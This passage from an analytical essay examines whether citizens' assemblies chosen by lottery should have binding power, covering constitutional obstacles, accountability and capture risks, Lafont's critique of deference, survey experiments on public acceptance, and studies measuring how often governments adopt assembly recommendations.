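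The automatic trigger put the assembly's proposal on the ballot unaltered within seven months, and no minister could delay or rewrite it. The government instead used its influence over the rules of the vote. A trigger is therefore much less useful if the authority can choose the threshold, the date and the budget for public information by itself.

### What constitutions allow

Even a yes vote above 60% would not have changed the law directly. British Columbia's Referendum Act binds the government to take steps within its own powers, such as introducing a bill, which the legislature must still pass. Canadian constitutional law helps explain this caution. In 1919 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, then the highest court for Canadian cases, struck down a Manitoba statute that would have let voters enact laws themselves, because it bypassed the lieutenant governor, the Crown's representative,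 who must assent to provincial laws. The judges added, without deciding the point, that a provincial legislature may delegate tasks but probably cannot create a new lawmaker with powers equal to its own. An assembly could therefore write regulations under a statute, as many Canadian agencies do, and the legislature could take the power back.

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to an elected Congress, so Guerrero's full plan would need a constitutional amendment. A narrower version could treat an assembly like a regulatory agency. Congress may let another body make binding rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it, a test the Supreme Court set in 1928 and applied again in 2025. Courts have rarely struck down a statute under this test. Selection by lottery is probably the greater difficulty. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the court held that people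 who exercise significant authority under federal law are officers of the United States. The Constitution allows only the president, the courts and the heads of departments to appoint them. A department head could perhaps appoint people chosen by lottery, but might then also be able to refuse or dismiss them.

Germany is stricter still, because the Basic Law lets parliament delegate rule-making only to the federal government, its ministers and the state governments. The Federal Constitutional Court also requires an unbroken chain of authority from the people to anyone who exercises state power, which normally runs through an election. An amendment might not help, because the Basic Law forbids amendments that affect its basic principle of democracy. It is an open question whether a lottery required by an act of parliament would satisfy that principle.

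### Who removes members who decide badly?

One objection to giving assemblies power to decide is that voters cannot remove their members. Guerrero replies that the power to remove politicians is of little use to people who do not know what those politicians did. According to Greene, he also distinguishes political accountability, meaning that others can remove you, from moral accountability, meaning your responsibility to the people your decisions affect. He thinks that members chosen by lottery can be as morally accountable as politicians. Greene answers that the threat of removal often makes officials take that responsibility seriously. She adds that elections give discontented people a party to join and a way to protest, and that without elections, mass movements would have nothing to organise around.

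Guerrero answers the concern about participation by saying that citizens would have about a 12% chance of serving at some point in their lives, which he considers more meaningful than the tiny chance of deciding an election. But little of that 12% can come from the national bodies. Twenty legislatures of 450 people each, serving three-year terms, would need 3,000 new members a year, so only about one American adult in 1,500 would ever sit on one. The rest must come from other bodies, presumably the state and local ones he also proposes. Nearly everyone would still have no vote on who makes national law.

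Greene's objection is serious against a system without elections, but much weaker against an assembly that decides one question while an elected parliament stays in place. Members who sit for a few weekends leave before anyone could remove them, so it matters more whether somebody can undo their decision. In Mansbridge's symposium, the law professor Ethan Leib made a similar point about jurors, who answer to no voters but work inside a court system that gives them a defined task and supervises them. He suggested that assembly members take an oath, and Landemore welcomed his suggestions. Courts provide a check of this kind on Michigan's commission. In 2023 a federal court found that the commission had relied too heavily on race in drawing 13 districts around Detroit, and ordered new maps. This protection fails when a decision does irreversible harm.

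### Would power attract the pressure that the lottery is meant to avoid?

Interested parties have little reason to bribe an advisory assembly, but they do have reason to bribe one that makes law, especially as its members will soon need jobs again. On the blog Equality by Lot, a review of Guerrero's book lists what they might offer members, including money for relatives, insider trading tips and comfortable positions once their terms end. The good behaviour of advisory assemblies is therefore weak evidence that binding ones would behave well.

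Guerrero would make the members' high salary depend on their having no contact with interested parties and accepting no benefits from them before or after their service, and he would monitor their compliance. He also argues that rotation makes influence expensive, since a company would have to win over new people every year. That applies to a company seeking lasting influence, but a company that cares about a single important vote would only have to win over members once. If a body of 300 split 155 to 145, changing six votes would reverse the result. A secret ballot would help, because the company could not confirm how members voted, but Equality by Lot notes that lobbyists could still reward people for what they say in public debates.

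Boston Review's *Lottocracy* raises a harder problem for Guerrero. Parliaments could adopt many of the same rules against job offers, so those rules do not favour a lottery. His case has to rest on capture caused by elections themselves, for example through the need to raise campaign money. A lottery removes that need, which seems a real advantage, though smaller than the one he claims.

Pressure can also reach members through the experts who teach them. Guerrero suggests choosing speakers at random from a pool accredited by the profession, with full disclosure of who pays them. An industry would then have to capture a whole field. This would work badly in a field where most experts work for the companies concerned.

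In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg thinks that writing laws is too open-ended a task for randomly selected citizens because it leaves elites too much room to steer them. He would have citizens oversee officials instead. His argument supports giving assemblies narrow questions rather than broad ones. British Columbia's assembly had one question, a fixed date and a public vote at the end, so anyone who wanted to influence the outcome also had to persuade the voters.

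## The case against binding power, and what the wider public accepts

Cristina Lafont thinks people outside an assembly have no good reason to treat its judgement as their own, even if its members have studied the question as carefully as British Columbia's did. She makes the argument at length in *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020) and more briefly in a chapter of the *De Gruyter Handbook of Citizens' Assemblies* (2023), edited by Reuchamps, Vrydagh and Welp.

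### Lafont's argument against deference

Like Guerrero, many defenders of binding assemblies claim that the members' conclusions show what an informed public would think. Lafont objects as follows:

1. Members resemble everyone else in the sense that they are ordinary people without political careers or hidden agendas. Outsiders can therefore trust their motives.
2. Obeying them requires a closer resemblance, because outsiders would also have to share their values and aims. In a society that disagrees about values, nobody shares those of a whole representative sample. The better the lottery works, the more disagreement it brings into the room.
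3. The members who end up in the minority heard the same experts and talked for just as long as the majority. An outsider therefore cannot tell which side she would have joined.
4. Outsiders did not choose the members and cannot remove them. Members speak only for themselves, so a woman in the assembly has no duty to defend the views of other women.
5. If the assembly's decision binds, outsiders have to obey a majority that may not share their values and does not answer to them. Lafont calls this blind deference.

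She predicts that binding assemblies would widen the gap between people's beliefs and the laws they live under, and so worsen the alienation that assemblies are supposed to cure.

She also worries about advisory assemblies if officials treat them as the voice of the public. She takes an example from the political scientist John Parkinson, who studied a citizens' jury on the restructuring of hospitals in Leicester, England. The jury recommended one course of action, and 150,000 people signed a petition for another. Lafont accepts that a jury can be closer to public opinion than a campaign, which may be polarised or serve a particular interest. But she sees no reason for officials to simply follow the jury when the two conflict. She thinks the conflict shows that the community has not settled the question and needs to debate it, using the reasons that persuaded the jurors.

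The third step is the weakest, because a vote does give outsiders some information. In a hypothetical assembly of 100, 50 members arrive in favour of a proposal and 50 against. After the discussions, 45 of the supporters still favour it and 25 of the opponents now do too, so it passes by 70 votes to 30. An outsider who opposes the proposal might think the same discussions would have had a 70% chance of persuading her, but they persuaded 50% of the members who started with her view. Organisers could publish such figures so that outsiders defer less blindly.

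The size of the majority matters too. When nearly all the members vote for a proposal, as in British Columbia, people with almost any starting view must have ended up supporting it. Lafont reports that the mayor of Gdańsk, Poland, agreed to treat an assembly's recommendations as binding if at least 80% of the members supported them, and that the city has carried out several.

Even a very high probability that an outsider would have changed her mind would not fully satisfy Lafont, because the outsider has not changed it and has to live under the decision now. The dispute depends on what makes a law legitimate. Guerrero needs something like the view that a law is legitimate because people would accept it after studying the question, while Lafont holds that it is legitimate only if they have a real chance to examine the reasons and accept or contest them.

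### Replies, and a further attack on government by lottery

One reply is that people already defer to others. Most have not read the laws their parliament passes, and those who voted for the losing parties did not choose the government. Lafont answers that voters authorised the parliament and can replace it. Pierre-Étienne Vandamme, in another chapter of the handbook, argues that elections are only one way to hold people to account. He suggests letting citizens outside an assembly recall it if it abuses its power, or having a separate assembly check that it follows its rules. He concedes that members would still not be accountable in the way that politicians are, and takes no position on whether this rules out giving them power.

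Another reply is that outsiders may not mind. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that people who see the members of a mini-public as "people like them" are more likely to support it and its conclusions. This is evidence that many people make the inference Lafont criticises, but it does not show that the inference is sound, since people can feel that members resemble them without knowing how those members voted or why.

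Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati extended Lafont's criticism in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), a book about systems like Guerrero's and Landemore's. They object that a lottery gives citizens only an equal chance of power, which very few will get, instead of the equal share they have when they vote. Like Greene in her review of Guerrero's book, they also defend political parties. Their objections and Greene's are weaker against an assembly that decides one question alongside an elected parliament, although everyone else still loses their say on that question.

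### Uses that leave the decision with everyone

Lafont would keep assemblies, but she judges them by whether they help all citizens influence policy or make the decisions for them. In her book, she recommends that citizens use assemblies to contest decisions. For example, a group that has lost a political fight can show that a representative sample sided with it after studying the issue. An assembly can also warn the public that existing policy conflicts with what informed people want, or start a debate on a subject most people have not yet thought about.

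Some of these uses exist. In Oregon, a citizens' jury studies a proposal before a popular vote and writes a statement of the key facts and the best reasons for and against. The state sends it to every registered voter with the official pamphlet. The political scientist James Fishkin would go further and let assemblies decide which citizens' initiatives reach the ballot. Civic groups could submit proposals with only a modest number of signatures, and an assembly would pick the best ones and could amend them before everyone voted.

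The Flemish bill for assemblies called by petition was another attempt to connect an assembly to people outside it. Each assembly would have had 75 residents chosen by lottery, 25 members of parliament and up to five of the petition's sponsors. Its decisions would have needed a majority of the whole body and a separate majority of the 75, so the politicians could not outvote the residents. An online discussion open to everyone would have taken place before the assembly, and a public hearing in parliament after it. The sponsors would have had a strong interest in publicising the result, and most assemblies have no such group. Lafont still places the design towards the weaker end of her scale because parliament would have kept the final say. The parliament rejected the bill, but in the same session it almost unanimously passed a non-binding resolution in favour of citizen participation.

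Lafont's test rules out a duty to enact what an assembly recommends. It allows a duty to reply and, it seems, an automatic referendum like British Columbia's. But her preferred uses need an attentive public, since an assembly whose only power is to inform people can fail if they never hear about it. She notes that America in One Room, for which Fishkin gathered 500 voters before the 2020 presidential election, depended entirely on the media to start any wider debate.

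*Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* is even more sceptical. It argues that a decision is legitimate only if citizens actively demand reasons from those in power, and that mini-publics can weaken that demand by serving the authorities that commission them. Its remedy is a political culture of debate, which a parliament cannot create by passing a law.

### Do people outside accept the result?

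Lafont's argument is about what people should accept, but researchers have also tested what they do accept, mostly by describing an invented decision and varying the details at random. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, ran a pre-registered experiment of this kind, publishing their design and analysis plan before collecting the data. They chose Ireland because people there know what a citizens' assembly is. In an earlier survey, about two thirds of Irish voters had heard of the national assembly of 2016 to 2018.

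In December 2020 and January 2021, researchers asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, paid for by higher taxes. Each respondent then read an account of how the decision was made. In a third of the accounts there was no assembly, in a third an assembly agreed with the respondent, and in a third it disagreed. In every account, either parliament or a referendum then decided against the respondent's wishes. The researchers studied people on the losing side because those who get what they want tend to call any process fair.

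Respondents rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision from 0 to 10. The average fairness ratings below are calculated from the published regression.

| | Parliament decides | Referendum decides |
|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Assembly disagrees with the respondent, and the decision follows it | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Assembly agrees with the respondent, and the decision overrules it | 5.0 | 6.9 |

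The people in the middle row are in the position that worries Lafont, because a group they did not choose has studied the question, disagreed with them and got its way. They still found the process fairer than people who lost without an assembly, by about one point when the two ways of deciding are combined. They were also more willing to accept the decision, by about 0.6 points. These gains are modest, roughly a third and a fifth of a standard deviation respectively.

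When the decision went against the assembly, the fairness gain fell by about half, and the gain in acceptance fell to 0.14 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Germann and colleagues found no sign that overruling an assembly left people less satisfied than having no assembly. They also found no reliable difference between overruling by politicians and by voters, although the study may have been too small to detect one.

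A referendum raised fairness ratings by about 1.5 points and acceptance ratings by about 1.2, more than an assembly did. This is consistent with Lafont's preference for giving everyone the last word. An assembly raised ratings only among people with little trust in politicians.

### Can an ignored assembly do harm?

In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) found that it can. In June and July 2020 they showed 3,102 people in Flanders mock newspaper articles about how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, the Flemish government asked 50 randomly chosen citizens for advice, and they recommended two measures, of which the government adopted both, one or neither. In the others, the government decided after internal discussion or after consulting experts and interest groups.

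On a scale from 1 to 7, a government that adopted both measures scored 0.64 points higher on fairness and 0.45 higher on acceptance of the decision than one that decided internally. A government that adopted neither scored 0.64 lower on fairness, 0.53 lower on acceptance and about a quarter of a point lower on trust. A government that adopted only one of the two scored between 0.15 and 0.32 points lower than one that decided internally. This is the most worrying result for governments that cherry-pick recommendations, but the researchers had not planned a specific test of it and advise caution.

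Both experiments found that following an assembly's advice helps, but their results differ on whether ignoring it does harm. The comparison groups may explain the difference. Germann and colleagues told all their respondents at the start that an assembly might consider the question. Those who then read that none had taken part may have marked the process down, which would make even an overruled assembly look good by comparison. The Belgian comparison articles did not mention assemblies. The government in the Belgian scenario also rejected advice it had itself requested, which looks more like a broken promise than a referendum going against an assembly does. Neither experiment was designed to test these explanations, and the countries and subjects also differed.

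The Belgian respondents were volunteers from a university panel and more often male, older, educated and interested in politics than the Flemish population. Since the Irish gains came from people with low trust, a different mix of respondents could change the size of the effect, and perhaps its direction.

Choosing members by lottery may matter less for legitimacy than its defenders think. Jacobs and Kaufmann, in *The right kind of participation?*, found that people rated a process with a mini-public as more legitimate than one without any participation, but no more legitimate than one open to anyone who wanted to join. If that holds generally, an authority that only wants its decisions accepted could choose a cheaper method, and the extra cost of an assembly would have to be justified by better advice.

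### Support for giving assemblies the last word

People may accept a government's decision to follow an assembly without wanting the government to be obliged to. Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2022), in *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*, surveyed more than 15,000 adults in 15 Western European countries in the spring of 2020. They asked how good an idea it would be, on a scale from 0 to 10, for citizens chosen by lottery to make decisions in place of politicians. The median answer was below the midpoint. The researchers chose this radical version fearing that people would approve of an advisory assembly merely because it seemed harmless. The result therefore does not measure support for advisory assemblies, which other studies have found more popular than binding ones. King's College London's *Study finds Europeans are not ready for citizens' assemblies*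 quotes the researchers' view that the public does not know enough about the benefits of assemblies.

In an experiment within the survey, the researchers also told some respondents how many of their compatriots supported certain policies, so that they could guess what a representative assembly would decide. Support for assemblies depended partly on expecting a favourable result. Using the same data, Pilet, Bedock and colleagues (2023), in *Support for Deliberative mini-Publics among the Losers of Representative Democracy*, found more support for assemblies among people who vote for opposition parties and people whose social group or opinions are poorly represented in parliament. Having one's opinions poorly represented appeared to matter most.

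These findings suggest that much of the support for binding assemblies comes from people who are losing under the present system and hope to do better under another. Some of them would lose again, since an assembly that mirrors the population will often reject minority views. They might then withdraw their support, although the Irish experiment gives some reason to think they would not, because distrustful respondents rated the process more highly even when the assembly had decided against them.

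Bächtiger's more recent *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* reports identical pre-registered experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland on which kinds of assembly people would accept. In these conjoint experiments, respondents judged invented designs whose features varied at random, so that researchers could see which features gained or lost support. In all three countries people found mini-publics moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power and autonomy. They also wanted safeguards, such as a large number of members or a large majority for each recommendation. Support for powerful mini-publics was higher among people who had taken part in one, and among people who trusted other citizens but not politicians. Most respondents wanted mini-publics as an addition to existing institutions.

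The wish for large majorities fits a weakness in Lafont's third step, because outsiders can learn more from a lopsided vote than from a close one. If a parliament wanted to bind itself to an assembly, a high threshold like Gdańsk's would probably meet less resistance than a simple majority, but it would also make it easier for a minority of members to block change.

### What answers to invented scenarios can show

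Because respondents are randomly assigned a version of the story, any differences between the groups' answers must, apart from chance, come from the differences between versions. Comparisons of actual assemblies lack this advantage, because governments choose the subject and often know in advance which advice they will like. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people judge a process partly by whether the authority follows the advice it asked for.

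These experiments are much weaker evidence about how a population would react to a real assembly. Everyone in an experiment reads about the assembly, whereas many people never hear of a real one. Even in the Irish study, 22% of respondents could not correctly say afterwards whether an assembly had taken part. Respondents also give their ratings within minutes, before any party or newspaper has attacked the decision and before anyone has paid the higher tax to fund a basic income. Neither experiment on ignored advice can show what happens when governments ignore one assembly after another.

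In the Irish and Belgian scenarios, the assembly only gave advice, which the authority or the voters then followed or rejected. Nobody read about an assembly whose decision was final, so the gains from followed advice may not carry over to a duty to enact. The scenarios also left out the reasons for a refusal. A parliament would need to know how such reasons affect people outside the assembly before choosing a duty to respond over a stronger one. Adding a version of the Belgian article in which the government explains its refusal would be an easy way to test this.

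## The view that political will matters more than design, and the studies that count outcomes

The Flemish respondents in Van Dijk and Lefevere's experiment thought less of a government that rejected advice it had asked for. Governments and parliaments often set such advice aside anyway. A common explanation, which scholars call cherry-picking, is that an authority adopts the recommendations that suit it and drops the others, whatever procedure connects it to the assembly. If this explanation is right, a better lottery for choosing members or a duty to respond changes little, because the outcome depends on what the politicians wanted before the assembly met.

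### What politicians gain and lose by listening

Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, called it an open question whether politicians would prefer a mini-public's informed opinion to the uninformed opinion of ordinary voters, and noted that electoral considerations favour the latter. A minister who follows 150 citizens against the wishes of five million voters still has to face those voters at the next election. Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, a dissertation on climate assemblies, also asks why a government should listen to an assembly rather than to organised groups that stand to lose from a change and can campaign against it.

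Pfeffer draws on research about why elected politicians put off decisions they believe to be right. Climate policy often costs voters money now and benefits them much later, after the government that introduced it has left office. Governments are more willing to adopt such policies when they feel fairly sure of re-election. Politicians also tend to care more about avoiding blame for unpopular decisions than about getting credit for popular ones, so it is often safer for them to keep a subject off the agenda or to pass a visible law that does little. An opposition party can benefit from attacking a decision even if it is close to the party's own position.

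A proposal that a minister supports can still fail because a coalition partner, another ministry or a second chamber of parliament blocks it. Political scientists call actors with this power veto players, and some studies have linked ambitious climate policy to having fewer of them. Pfeffer quotes Robert Habeck, Germany's vice chancellor and climate minister from 2021 to 2025, as saying that politicians can discuss some measures calmly but never get them passed, because they start to ask "What will my next party congress think?" The politicians who receive an assembly's report face this pressure even though the assembly's members do not.

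An assembly can sometimes make a decision safer for politicians by taking part of the blame. Goodin and Dryzek describe the citizens' jury on Leicester's hospitals that Lafont uses as an example. After four years of planning, the health authority had announced that Glenfield, one of the city's three hospitals, would specialise in rehabilitation and chronic care. This meant moving a heart unit and breast care services that public donations had largely paid for, which provoked the petition Lafont mentions. The jury agreed that one hospital should specialise but chose a different one, which delighted the protesters. The authority could easily accept the change because it kept the reorganisation it wanted, and an administrator called the jury the biggest single factor in getting the review moving again. On this account, the jury and the petitioners agreed more than Lafont's use of the case suggests.

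Goodin and Dryzek also mention a citizens' jury that New South Wales paid for, on a deposit scheme for drinks containers. The beverage industry reportedly got the state's premier, Bob Carr, to promise in advance that he would introduce no legislation, whatever the jury recommended. If that is true, no improvement to the jury itself could have changed the result.

Politicians might also listen to an assembly because its support would help them persuade voters. Pfeffer and two co-authors tested this in three American survey experiments and one German one between 2021 and 2024. Respondents read an endorsement of a carbon tax from a citizens' assembly, the government, an environmental group or, in the later studies, scientists. When the tax would cost households about $50 a month, endorsements raised support for it. The assembly's endorsement did no more than the government's or the environmental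 group's, and the scientists' endorsement did the most. Telling people more about how the assembly worked slightly increased the effect of its endorsement. A survey cannot reproduce months of news coverage, but these results give a politician little reason to pay for an assembly just to win over the public.

### Proposals in Spanish towns

The most detailed test of cherry-picking is *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018), which studied 39 participatory processes that municipalities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid held between 2007 and 2011. In 2014 the researchers used official documents, press reports, participants' blogs and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to the proposals, taking at most 20 from each process so that none would dominate. *Tracing the Impact of Proposals from Participatory Processes* (Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith, 2016) gives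 the original sample as 611 proposals from 25 municipalities. The researchers removed those on which important informants contradicted each other, which left 571, and they report what happened to 555 of these.

They sorted proposals into three groups. A proposal counted as rejected if the authority turned it down or never acted on it, even if officials had formally accepted it. It counted as modified if the authority carried out only part of it or changed it substantially, for example by building a facility in a different part of town. The rest, about 36%, were fully implemented, and the other two groups each made up about 32%. Only three of the 39 processes had no fully implemented proposals, and only four had all of theirs implemented.

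Authorities therefore acted on about two thirds of what people asked for. Font and colleagues attribute this partly to how modest most of the proposals were, such as paving a section of road, which rarely threatens anyone.

They then used a multilevel regression to estimate which features made a proposal more likely to succeed. Proposals from the same process share a town, organisers and officials, so treating them as independent evidence would make the results look more certain than they are. The multilevel model accounts for this by separating differences between proposals from differences between processes. The estimates below come from 540 proposals.

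| Feature | Rejected | Modified or partly implemented | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits existing policy | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Challenges existing policy | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Lowest cost | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| Highest cost | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Outside funding available | 21% | 31% | 49% |
| No outside funding | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Politicians and officials both strongly in favour | 20% | 34% | 46% |
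| Only one or neither strongly in favour | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Process met all three quality criteria | 23% | 31% | 45% |
| Process met none of them | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Participatory budgeting | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| Other processes | 36% | 34% | 30% |

Support, meaning the backing of governing politicians and the civil servants responsible, had the largest effect. In the model, the odds of a better outcome are about five times higher with full support than without it, about four times higher at the lowest cost than at the highest, and about two and a half times higher for a proposal that fits existing policy. Because these effects multiply, a cheap proposal that fits existing policy and has full support has odds more than 50 times better than an expensive one that challenges existing policy and has no support, although few proposals are likely to be at either extreme. The town's size, wealth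 and previous experience of public participation made no clear difference.

The figure for support is probably too high. The researchers asked about support years later, when their informants already knew which proposals had gone ahead. Officials have a reason to remember doubting the proposals they dropped and liking the ones they carried out. The researchers compared the informants' accounts, but this could not remove a bias that most of them shared.

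The results for design are hard to reconcile with the claim that procedure changes little. In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend money that the authority has already set aside, and they often choose people to monitor the spending. The authority therefore has fewer opportunities to change a proposal and may be caught if it does. Meeting all three quality criteria (facilitators, outside consultants and good information for participants) raised the chance of full implementation by 21 percentage points, compared with 16 points for fitting existing policy and 29 for official support.

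But the design variables add less to the model than these gaps suggest. Once the model includes the features of the proposals, adding the type and quality of the process improves its fit only slightly. One of two standard criteria for including extra variables narrowly favours adding them, and the other does not. Participatory budgeting also clearly outperformed only strategic planning, whose proposals may just take longer to carry out. Font and colleagues suggest that an authority that pays for facilitators and good information has already committed to listening, in which case quality is partly a sign of political will. Quality was almost unrelated to whether officials supported particular proposals (the correlation was 0.06), so it does not seem to be just a sign that they liked the ideas. Officials who ran better processes might still have been more willing to listen to ideas they disliked.

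Most of these processes were not assemblies chosen by lottery. Eight were participatory budgets, 14 were strategic planning exercises, eight were permanent bodies (mostly advisory councils), and nine were temporary processes such as one-off consultations. The sample also included few of the worst processes, because these leave no records. A national assembly on climate or technology will usually make more expensive and more challenging proposals than a Spanish neighbourhood process, so on this evidence fewer of them are likely to be adopted. The study cannot show whether selection by lottery gives an assembly's advice extra weight.

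### Adoption without influence

Font and colleagues counted what authorities did, and they accept that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without participation. A government can adopt an assembly's recommendation without being influenced by it, because it might have made the same decision at the same time anyway. The New South Wales government, for example, may have agreed with the energy juries on things it already planned to do.

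Denmark shows how hard it is to separate the effects of political will and design. Its Board of Technology began holding consensus conferences in 1987. At each one, about 15 lay people question experts in public for several days and write a report. Parliament and the parties are expected to answer the report, although no law requires it. After the conferences of the late 1980s, parliament limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance and banned the irradiation of all food except dry spices. It also kept genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme. Goodin and Dryzek count this as influence on legislation, but they concede that a sceptic could say the government would have done the same anyway.

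Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies commissioned deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people answer a survey before and after discussing a subject with experts. Customers became much more willing to pay for renewable energy, and a 1999 state law required retailers to get about 3% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2009. Fishkin, who organised the polls, credits them with the change. More cautious observers quoted by Goodin and Dryzek think the polls gave campaigners evidence for something they had long argued, a weaker but still useful kind of influence.

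An assembly can also influence policy without its recommendations being adopted, and a count of adopted recommendations would miss that influence. In 2003 the British government organised a public debate on genetically modified crops called "GM Nation?", which included ten small groups that each met for two days. Participants in both the groups and the open meetings urged caution. The government replied that it would keep judging each crop case by case, which was already its policy. But Goodin and Dryzek point out that the government had wanted to move policy in favour of the crops and did not succeed.

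Authorities that report on themselves tend to confuse adoption with influence. Berlin's state government said that it had fully or partly taken up 43 of the 47 recommendations (91%) of its climate assembly. Pfeffer and eight co-authors found that only two (4%) had changed a decision. As in Scotland, the government could report a high figure without lying, by listing policies it already had. Any ranking of assemblies that relies on the commissioning bodies' own reports will have the same problem.

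Polish cities should provide a good test of such reports because their politicians treat the recommendations of citizens' assemblies as politically, though not legally, binding. Szymaniak-Arnesen, in *Does the Formulation of Citizens' Assemblies' Proposals Matter for Their Implementation?*, compares official reports on 210 recommendations from four local climate assemblies held in 2021 and 2023. The study recodes each city's own categories of progress on a common scale and examines whether a recommendation's wording makes it easier for officials to treat it as something they already do.

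### Judging influence at six climate assemblies

For each of 488 recommendations, Pfeffer's team asked whether the government would have made the same decision at the same time without the assembly. The recommendations came from national climate assemblies in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland and the United Kingdom, and from Berlin's climate assembly, all held between 2019 and 2022. The team compared policy before and after each assembly in 410 documents, and interviewed or surveyed 76 people with inside knowledge, including officials who had worked on the policies.

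Two researchers coded each recommendation by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the assembly had influenced the decision with how likely it would be if it had not. A credible insider's confirmation could be enough to establish influence, and so could several weaker clues together, such as a new idea that appeared in law in almost the same words and cost little. A government's public claim to have followed the citizens counted for almost nothing, because a government would probably make that claim either way.

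About two thirds of the recommendations went further than existing climate policy, and only one was weaker. But the team found only 51 that were influential. France accounted for 48 of these, about a third of its assembly's proposals. Two came from Berlin, one from Austria, and none from Germany's national assembly, Scotland or the United Kingdom. The team could not decide whether another 62 were influential.

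Governments had ignored or rejected a little over half of the recommendations that had no influence. The others added nothing substantial to policies that already existed or were planned. Assembly design is partly responsible for this second kind of failure, since members who do not know what a ministry is planning are likely to recommend it. Pfeffer's team suggest involving officials more systematically, without letting them limit what members can propose.

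Even the influential recommendations mostly went in a direction that part of the government already favoured. They usually added something to an existing initiative or sped it up. Eight introduced an idea that policymakers had not seriously considered, and seven helped end a deadlock, for instance between ministries. The team found no case in which an assembly stopped a government's plan or reversed its position. This fits the view that political will comes first, but also shows that an assembly can help one side of a divided government win.

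Pfeffer explains the difference between France and the rest by how much power political leaders delegated and how firmly they backed the process. The other assemblies lacked this support for various reasons:

- Civil society groups organised Germany's 2021 climate assembly without any official commission, hoping to influence the next coalition agreement.
- The British parliament set up its assembly, but the government took little part.
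- Austria's Conservatives came to see the assembly as a project of their Green coalition partners and called it unrepresentative.
- Some members of the Scottish government felt that parliament had imposed the assembly on them.
- In Berlin, a Green minister used the assembly to put pressure on her coalition partners.

Scotland's assembly had a sophisticated design and was backed by a legal duty to respond, but the team could not identify any decision that it changed. Einhauser, who reached a similar conclusion in a thesis, is one of the co-authors, so the two findings are not independent.

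The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one success among six cases. France also differed in the scale of its media coverage, the protests that preceded the assembly, and the team of lawyers who helped members draft their proposals. Providing the lawyers was a design choice. Because the French government drafted a law from the recommendations, the coders also judged individual recommendations more likely to have had influence. That was sensible, but it means the same political commitment served as both evidence of influence and the explanation for it.

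Pfeffer's standard may also be too strict. Suppose an expert commission and an assembly both call for the same measure, and either would have been enough to persuade the government. Neither was necessary, so the standard would count neither as an influence. The study also stopped following each assembly after roughly one to three years and did not count slower effects on public debate. Insiders can overstate or understate an assembly's influence, since a minister may credit the citizens to avoid blame and an official may claim to have planned everything already. When Pfeffer submitted the dissertation, the paper that sets out the method was still under review, and the journal had asked for major revisions. These problems make the exact counts less certain than they look, though they don't make it likely that the assemblies with no measured influence were in fact powerful.

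### Fitting the assembly to the obstacle

If politics decides what happens to a recommendation, designers can try to plan for the politics. Pfeffer and Newig, in *Political embedding of climate assemblies*, argue that designers should begin by asking who is blocking a policy and how each actor will try to use the assembly. They think such strategic use is unavoidable and often welcome, because politicians who see nothing to gain from an assembly will ignore it. For each of four simplified situations, they asked which design choices would make ambitious climate policy more likely.

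| What blocks the policy | Who should commission the assembly | Whose views it most needs to include | Wide publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government fears public resistance | The responsible ministry | Groups that could mobilise against the policy | Effect unclear |
| A ministry is caught between business and environmental groups | The responsible ministry | The interest groups in conflict | Not necessary |
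| Coalition partners are deadlocked | Several ministries together, or a body above them | The politicians in conflict | Effect unclear |
| The government has no interest in acting | The opposition, citizens or an automatic rule | Less important | Necessary |

This undermines some general advice about assemblies. For example, organisers often want as much publicity as possible, but publicity could make it harder for deadlocked coalition partners to give way without losing face, or alert opponents whom a nervous government would prefer not to provoke. An assembly meant to challenge an inactive government, however, has little power except through the attention it attracts.

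The scheme fits what happened in Berlin, where one minister commissioned an assembly during a coalition dispute. But it is a thought experiment, and Pfeffer and Newig knew about several of these assemblies when they wrote it, so the fit does not test the scheme. They also judge each choice by whether it advances climate policy. An industry that wanted to weaken a law could use the same table to decide which assembly to support.

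Their scheme makes the contrast between political will and design look less sharp. Organisers largely control the facilitation, the lottery and the choice of speakers, and the Scottish case suggests that doing these well is not enough. Politicians decide who commissions the assembly, what formal role it has and what follow-up it gets, but these are also matters of design. Evidence that assemblies have influence when leaders delegate power therefore supports one kind of design as well as the view that political will matters.

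Pfeffer concludes that assemblies should depend less on the goodwill of elected politicians, and mentions options such as second chambers chosen by lottery, rights to delay or veto decisions, and assemblies that citizens can convene themselves. The findings that sceptics cite against assemblies are therefore also an argument for giving them more power. But a parliament would have to vote for such powers, and politicians who would ignore an assembly's advice have little reason to create one they cannot ignore. They may find it easier to agree on a general rule before a dispute begins, when they don't know which of them the first assembly will embarrass.

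## Ireland and France: national assemblies followed from recommendation to law

In July 2016 the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, passed a resolution that set up a new citizens' assembly on five subjects and specified how its reports would be handled. Parliament would refer each report to a committee and debate the committee's conclusions. The government would then have to respond to every recommendation and, if it accepted one that required a referendum, say when it expected to hold the vote. It did not have to accept any of them. Three years later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, made another assembly a much stronger promise but set out almost no procedure for keeping it. Comparing the two countries can help show whether tighter links between assemblies and lawmaking lead to more recommendations being adopted.

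### Abortion in Ireland

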